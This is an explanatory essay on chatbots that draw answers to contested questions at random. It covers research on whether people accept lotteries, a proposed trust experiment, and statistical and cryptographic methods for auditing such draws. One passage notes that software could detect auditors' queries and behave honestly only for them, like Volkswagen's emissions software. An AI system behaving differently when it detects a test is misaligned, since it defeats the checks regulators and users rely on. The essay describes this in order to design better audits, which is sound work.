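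The reluctance shrinks as the stakes fall. When two friends couldn't choose between a play and a concert, 52% of students accepted a coin toss, more than the 42% who thought the reasons for each were equal. For a dispute over whose name should come first on an article, 30% accepted a coin toss. Real institutions follow a similar pattern. Football teams toss a coin to decide which end each team starts at, but after a coin settled a semi-final of the 1968 European championship, the sport replaced that method with penalty kicks.

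When it comes to lotteries, energy policy is closer to the hospital case than to the concert case. Keren and Teigen describe a 1997 Swiss survey by Felix Oberholzer-Gee, Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey on how to choose a site for nuclear waste. Only 26% of a large representative sample found a lottery acceptable. Negotiation, a decision that needed parliament's approval and a choice by foreign experts were each acceptable to more people.

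### Which random decisions people accept

Keren and Teigen then changed the hospital story, or the wording of the question, to see what would make chance more acceptable. The table shows the share of students who chose the random option.

| Change | Before the change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The two doctors are strong-minded and neither gives way | 23% | 48% |
| The third doctor asks whether anyone has a better idea than a coin | 23% | 40% |
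| The option is to "use a random device" instead of to toss a coin | 30% | 67% |
| The option is to give both patients an equal chance | 30% | 78% |

Stressing the conflict roughly doubled support for a coin flip. This is encouraging for drawing answers at random on contested questions, since neither side gives way on them. It also suggests that people would resist a reply less if it explained how people disagree before it gave the result of a draw.

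Wording has a larger and less reassuring effect. Most students in one group approved of equal chances in the abstract, but most in another rejected the coin flip that would have provided them. Students disliked the concrete act of leaving a life to chance, not the coin in particular. When a separate group had to decide by chance and could choose among a coin, a blind draw of names, a random room number and a nurse's choice, more of them ranked the coin fairest than any other method. A company could therefore survey people, find that most want an AI to give every opinion a fair chance, and still face an outcry when users learned that a random number had picked their answer.

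People also find chance more acceptable when they suspect the person in charge of bias. In a story about two patients who need the same kidney, students rated flipping a coin at 3.7 out of 10 for acceptability. When the doctor was a distant relative of one of the patients, the rating rose to 5.5. Students still gave ratings of about 6 to letting the related doctor pick either patient, so they did not clearly favour the coin. Users might similarly become more accepting of randomness in a chatbot's answers if they suspect its developer of having a stake in the answer. For example, an AI company whose data centres need a great deal of electricity might have a stake in nuclear power.

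Students considered a coin toss unsuitable even when the two claims were practically identical. Those who read only about two middle-aged women who needed the same bed rated it 3.0, close to the 3.3 that other students gave it for the young man and the older woman. Only students who had just read about the man and the older woman saw the difference, and they rated the coin 5.5 for the two women. Chatbot users would rarely have such a comparison in front of them, so they might not notice when a question was unusually well suited to a random draw.

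These findings apply only partly to chatbots. People should be more tolerant of chance in a chatbot's answer about nuclear power, which decides nothing by itself, than in a coin flip that determines who gets hospital treatment. The coin also gives even odds, and nobody in these experiments judged a draw weighted 60/40 by public opinion. People might find the weighting more democratic, or they might ask why a model with data on majority opinion would ever give the opposite answer. But everyone in the hospital stories knew about the coin beforehand. Users who discovered a secret draw could also complain that the company had presented its result as advice.

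### Finding out later

A user could learn that an answer was drawn at random weeks after acting on it, most likely by comparing answers with other people. Suppose the model answers yes 60% of the time, and a user compares answers with three friends who asked the same question. A user who got a yes has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of finding at least one friend who got a no, while a user who got a no has a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of finding at least one who got a yes. People who get the less common answer are therefore more likely to discover that the answers vary.

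Discovering that the answers vary doesn't tell people why. They may conclude that the chatbot is unreliable, as many of the participants who read conflicting passages about Nobel laureates did. They may suspect that it tells people what they want to hear, or that it has profiled them. In each case they would be blaming the model for a fault it may not have. If a journalist or the company then explains that the answers come from a planned draw, those suspicions may fade, but people then object to the use of chance.

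Labeling the reply as randomly drawn would make the draw honest and remove the surprise. Users would probably rely less on the verdict from the start, as they should. The label might also protect trust in the chatbot's other answers, because users who know that one kind of answer is drawn at random have less reason to suspect the rest. That is a guess until somebody compares users who read the label first with users who find out about the draw afterwards.

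### An experiment on drawn answers

Researchers could make that comparison by giving each participant one reply to a contested question and varying what the participant learns about it. With six groups, they could tell the main explanations apart.

| Group | The reply | What the person learns next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A verdict that is the same for everyone | Nothing |
| 2 | The same verdict as in group 1 | A different company's chatbot gave someone else the opposite answer |
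| 3 | An unlabelled drawn verdict | Nothing |
| 4 | An unlabelled drawn verdict | The same chatbot gave someone else the opposite answer |
| 5 | An unlabelled drawn verdict | The same, and that the company draws answers at random from a poll |
| 6 | A drawn verdict with a label and the odds | The same chatbot gave someone else the opposite answer |

A seventh group could read the arguments and the poll figures without any verdict. All participants would state their opinion on nuclear power before and after the reply, to show how far it moved them, and would rate their trust in the chatbot. They would then answer a set of factual questions with the chatbot's help. The chatbot should get most of these right and a few wrong, without telling participants which. The share of correct answers they follow measures warranted reliance, and the share of wrong answers they follow shows whether any new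 caution helps them reject errors.

Groups 2 and 4 both see a conflicting answer, but only group 4 gets it from the same chatbot, so the difference between them would show how much harm self-contradiction does beyond ordinary disagreement between sources. Comparing groups 4 and 5 would show whether people mind a deliberate draw more or less than an unexplained contradiction. Group 6 tests whether labeling the draw helps. If group 6 follows correct factual answers as often as group 1 does, while group 5 follows fewer, the harm comes from hiding the draw. If groups 5 and 6 both follow fewer, drawing answers reduces trust in correct ones even when the draw is labeled. If no group differs from group 1, worries about trust give little reason to avoid drawn answers, though critics' other objections would remain.

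The study would need to be much larger than most studies so far. Suppose researchers measured each person's reliance with one factual question, and 80% of group 1 followed the chatbot's correct answer. By the usual formula, they would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%, and about 1,090 to detect a fall to 75%. Asking each person several questions would reduce these numbers. The researchers should also contact everyone again a week or two later, and tell part of group 3 about the draw only then, since that is when many real users would find out.

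Researchers could also vary the explanation, telling some people that the company "gives every opinion a fair chance" and others that "a random number chose your answer". If the hospital experiments are a guide, the first explanation will get far more approval than the second, although both describe the same software.

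## What an outside checker can establish

A company that says its chatbot "gives every opinion a fair chance" is making a promise about odds, which users have to take on trust. Journalists, researchers and regulators can usually check a company's promise only against the chatbot's replies. How much they can infer from those replies depends on whether the company promised a single answer or a set of odds.

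### Contradictions and counts

If the company promised that everyone gets the same answer, a checker can show this is false with two opposite verdicts on the same question, provided both queries had the same wording, went to the same version of the model and followed no earlier conversation. Matching verdicts are weaker evidence, because even after 300 in a row, a checker can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of replies differ.

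If a model correctly answers yes to 60% of users and no to 40%, 48% of pairs of answers will contradict each other, so a contradictory pair is no evidence against the company. A model that tossed a fair coin would contradict itself in 50% of pairs, and a checker would need about 4,900 pairs to tell that from 48%. If the software reversed the odds and answered no to 60% of users, the rate would still be 48%, so the contradiction rate could not expose the mistake however many pairs the checker collected.

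The checker has to count verdicts instead. To estimate a share of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of queries is

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 370

Testing a promise takes fewer. Let the company promise 60% when the real figure is 50%, and let the checker accept a 5% risk of accusing an honest company and want an 80% chance of catching this one. Then

n = [1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 190

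Comparing two groups of users takes more, because the checker has to estimate both shares. If one group gets yes 60% of the time and the other 50%, the number for each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 390

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the work, so a difference between 60% and 55% takes about 1,530 queries per group.

These formulas apply only if the developer makes a fresh draw for every query. If the developer draws once per user, 370 queries from one account give the checker only one draw, so the checker needs 370 accounts.

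The checker also has to sort the replies into yes and no, and sending more queries won't correct sorting errors. If the checker's software misreads one yes in ten as a no, a true yes rate of 60% will look like 54%, and the company may fail a test it should have passed.

### A hundred questions

A checker who cares about political balance will want to test many questions.

| What the checker wants to know | Queries for one question | Queries for 100 questions |
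|---|---|---|
| The share of yes answers, to within 5 points | 370 | 37,000 |
| Whether a promised 60% is really 50% | 190 | 19,000 |
| Whether two groups get 60% and 50% | 780 | 78,000 |

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so 78,000 replies of 300 tokens each might cost about a hundred dollars. It is harder to send that many queries through the ordinary app from accounts that look like those of real users.

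False alarms are a bigger problem than the number of queries. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, an honest model will fail about five of 100 tests and has a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of passing them all. A newspaper that published those five failures as proof of cheating would be wrong. The usual correction is to divide the 5% risk among the 100 tests, which leaves 0.05% for each. Testing a promised 60% then takes about 450 queries per question instead of 190, and comparing two groups on all 100 questions takes about 185,000 queries.

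A checker who only wants to know whether the company misses its targets in general can combine the results into one test. If every target was 60% and the model's actual rate was 50%, ten queries per question, or 1,000 in all, would usually reveal the discrepancy. If the errors all favour the same political side, about two queries per question are enough. The combined test doesn't show which questions went wrong, so the checker would then need larger samples on the suspicious ones.

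### Favouritism behind the odds

Randomness makes it easier for a company to hide that it treats some users differently. When everyone is supposed to get the same answer, two users can detect favouritism by comparing the answers they got, but random draws produce different answers even when the company treats users alike. A user who gets five yeses in a row from separate draws can't show special treatment, because if each draw has a 60% chance of yes, about 8% of users who make five draws will get the same result.

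An overall count can miss favouritism. If half of the users get yes 70% of the time and the other half 50%, the total is 60%, the same as if everyone got yes 60% of the time. A checker who knows which two groups to compare needs only about 93 queries from each to detect the difference. A checker who doesn't know might compare users by traits such as age, region and language, but each comparison adds to the risk of a false alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate, ten comparisons on each of 100 questions would produce about 50 false alarms.

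Small favoured groups are even harder to detect. If 5% of users get a yes 90% of the time, the company can keep the overall rate at 60% by giving everyone else a yes 58.4% of the time. A checker with ordinary accounts would need about 7,600 queries to detect the 1.6-point shortfall, and still wouldn't know which users were favoured.

The company might also recognise the checker. Several hundred identical queries from new accounts are easy to spot, and the software could use honest odds only for those accounts. Volkswagen's engine software did something similar when it detected an emissions test.

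### Two real checks of political answers

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested chatbots' voting advice before the general election of 29 October 2025. According to Euronews (2025), the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. Fifteen parties had won seats in the 2023 election, which makes about 3,000 profiles, and 12,000 queries if each chatbot received each profile once.

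Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that four chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one of them did so in over 80%. If each profile fitted its own party best, the two parties should have ranked first about 13% of the time. With 12,000 queries the margin of error is under one percentage point, so chance cannot explain the gap. Even a chatbot that ignored the profile and drew a party in proportion to the 2023 vote would have named these two less often, about 39% of the time.

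The University of Amsterdam (2025) adds that some parties almost never appeared in the advice, even for voters who matched them perfectly. A checker can establish such an omission with few queries. If a party should appear in 5% of replies, 59 replies without it are enough to reject that figure at the usual significance threshold. NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections* reports a later test in which the Dutch regulator found that chatbots systematically overlooked local parties.

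The Dutch figures are good evidence that chatbots steered many voters to the wrong party. But to learn whether one voter would get the same advice twice, a checker has to send the same profile many times.

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, acted on much thinner evidence in July 2025. According to American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025), a sympathetic account, he relied on a test in which researchers at MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group, asked six chatbots to rank the last five US presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Most put Donald Trump last, and one refused to answer. If each chatbot got the question once, the test consisted of six queries. Bailey sent demand letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that he threatened a claim for deceptive business practices.

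One reply can show that a chatbot sometimes puts Trump last, but the true rate could be 20% or 95%. Agreement between chatbots is better evidence of a pattern. If five chatbots ordered the presidents at random, the chance that at least four would put Trump last would be under 1%. But models trained on much the same text would tend to agree even if nobody had tampered with them.

Bailey's letters, as quoted by Reason, asked whether the chatbots "were trained to distort historical facts". More queries would not have settled that, because no company had published a correct ranking to compare the replies with. Records of how the companies trained their models might settle it, so Bailey's demand for internal information suited his accusation better than the test that prompted the demand.

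### When temperature zero still varies

Even if the developer lets a checker set the temperature to 0, the model's answers may still vary by chance. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). The company got 80 different replies, and the most common one came up only 78 times.

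All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so a checker comparing texts would count a difference even though the facts agree. Audits of answers to contested questions should therefore compare their conclusions rather than the wording.

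The cause is the batch-size rounding described earlier. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that the sums for each request run in the same order however busy the server is, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. The new routines were slower even after some optimisation, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 replies in a separate trial on a smaller model.

A faster method, *LLM-42* (2026), generates text normally, then verifies it and redoes any part that doesn't match. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have also added a deterministic mode.

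When yes and no are almost tied, a company that sincerely promised to give every user the same answer could still break that promise in a few replies out of a thousand. A checker who finds two contradictory replies has therefore shown that the promise was broken, but not that anyone meant to treat users differently.

### Comparing two endpoints

A checker can also compare whole replies to test whether two endpoints, the addresses to which software sends queries for a model, behave alike. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a comparison of two samples. The checker collects replies from both endpoints and measures whether replies from the same endpoint resemble each other more than replies from different ones. Repeating the measurement many times, with the endpoint labels on the replies shuffled each time, shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

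The same test could compare replies to two kinds of user. It might detect differences that a count of verdicts misses, such as fuller arguments in the replies to one group. Sorting the replies into yes and no should work better for detecting a shift in the verdicts, because it removes the variation in wording that can obscure the result.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that when a provider secretly ran a compressed version of a smaller model, the test's detection rate was usually about 5% and always below 20%. The test can also raise false alarms, because the same model may produce noticeably different replies under different software.

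### Targets, probabilities and logs

Companies can make checking much easier, starting by publishing the target distribution of answers. A published target proves only what the company promised, but without one, a checker who finds that the AI answers yes 50% of the time can't tell whether that is a violation. The company should publish the target, with any filters and weights, before the audit, so that it can't adjust the target to fit the results.

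A checker with access to token probabilities can read the model's chance of saying yes directly instead of estimating it. If the model must answer in one word, this takes a single query, whereas 370 ordinary queries would only place the chance within 5 points. Longer replies are harder to check because a yes can be worded in many ways. The probabilities also don't prove that the software actually used them to pick the answer. If ordinary software makes the random choice and then instructs the model to argue one side, the model's probabilities reflect only that instruction.

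The company could also supply false probabilities. Under *IMMACULATE* (2026), the company publishes a cryptographic hash of its model, a short fingerprint that would change if the model did. With every reply, it sends a similar fingerprint of the scores behind each token. An auditor posing as an ordinary user can then demand proof that the scores came from that model. The company doesn't know which queries come from the auditor, so it can't be honest only on those.

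A log of every draw lets a checker examine what real users received. With a million entries, the margin of error on the overall share is about 0.1 percentage points, and the checker can compare even small groups. But the company writes the log, so the log alone is only the company's account of what it did. The company could redraw until it got the answer it wanted and record only the last attempt.

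### Fixing the random numbers in advance

A company that commits to its random numbers beforehand can prove that it didn't choose a user's verdict. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) explains the method with airport searches. In the morning, the security agency picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope. Officials then roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number to get the day's key. A fixed formula turns the key and a traveller's name into a decision to search or not. In the evening, the agency reveals its secret number so that anyone can check the decisions.

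A chatbot could use the same procedure:

1. The company publishes its target of 60% yes, its formula, and a hash of a secret seed.
2. A public source then produces a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. For each request, the formula combines the seed, the public number, the user's number and the question's number into a value between 0 and 1. The verdict is yes if the value is below 0.6.
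4. At the end of the day the company reveals the seed, and users recompute their own verdicts.

The hash stops the company from changing the seed later, but the company could have tried many seeds before committing to a convenient one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) warns about this kind of search in a related setting. To give ten chosen users a yes, the company would have to try about 165 seeds on average, and for 20 users about 27,000, which a computer can do almost instantly. The public number prevents this kind of search because it doesn't exist until the company has committed to a seed. The secret seed is still useful because without it users could work out their verdicts in advance and open new accounts until they got a verdict they liked.

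The methods for making a random draw checkable are well established. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes election audits that fix the list of ballots first and then use public randomness to draw a sample. The US standards institute NIST runs a beacon, a service that publishes random numbers, which can replace dice.

Revealing the seeds can expose even a single doctored verdict, which counting replies can't do. Only a few users need to check. If the company changed the verdicts of 1,000 users and each had a 1% chance of checking, the probability that nobody would notice would be about 0.004%. But the check is unreliable if the company controls the user and question numbers, because it could try several until the formula gave the verdict it wanted. If the company refuses to reveal the seed, the public knows that it broke the procedure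 but can't tell which verdicts it changed.

### Running the model again

Recomputing a verdict is easy when ordinary software makes the draw. If the language model draws the answer itself, token by token, the checker has to run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to do this despite rounding differences. Most current software adds a random amount, determined by the seed, to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A checker with the same model and seed can therefore predict nearly every token, and over 98% matched in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

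When a token doesn't match, the checker measures how far the token's total fell short of the winning token's. Tampering tends to produce larger gaps than rounding does. The researchers could detect a heavily compressed model almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and the wrong seed within 100 to 500. Smaller faults, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, could take thousands of tokens to detect. When the checker had to allow for several kinds of hardware, the standard score sometimes couldn't detect them at all.

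When a verdict is drawn at random, a company could change only the token that decides between yes and no. The model would then argue for the new verdict as usual, and every later token would match. An average over the whole reply might hide the change, so the checker should examine the deciding token separately.

Faults in sampling also happen by accident. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen. If a question had two possible one-word answers with 60/40 odds, a fault that always excluded the more likely token would give every user the minority's answer.

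The method requires the model's parameters, so outsiders can use it on openly released models but not on closed ones such as ChatGPT or Claude. A regulator with confidential access could run it for them. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for access by letting a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the model, but they are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation that a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

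### What counting replies leaves out

Even a perfect match between replies and target doesn't show that the developer chose the right population. A model set to Pew's national poll and one set to Gallup's local poll would lean opposite ways on nuclear plants, yet each would pass an audit against its own target. People have to argue about whose opinions should count, because querying the models more won't help them decide.

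The frequency of each answer does not show whether a particular user was well served. One user may get a no supported by an invented construction cost, while another gets a no with accurate figures and a fair account of the other side, and both are counted the same way. To find out how often replies mislead, someone has to read them and check their claims. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points could take about 385 replies. The result would still be an average over many users, so the person given the invented figure would not learn from it that anything was wrong.
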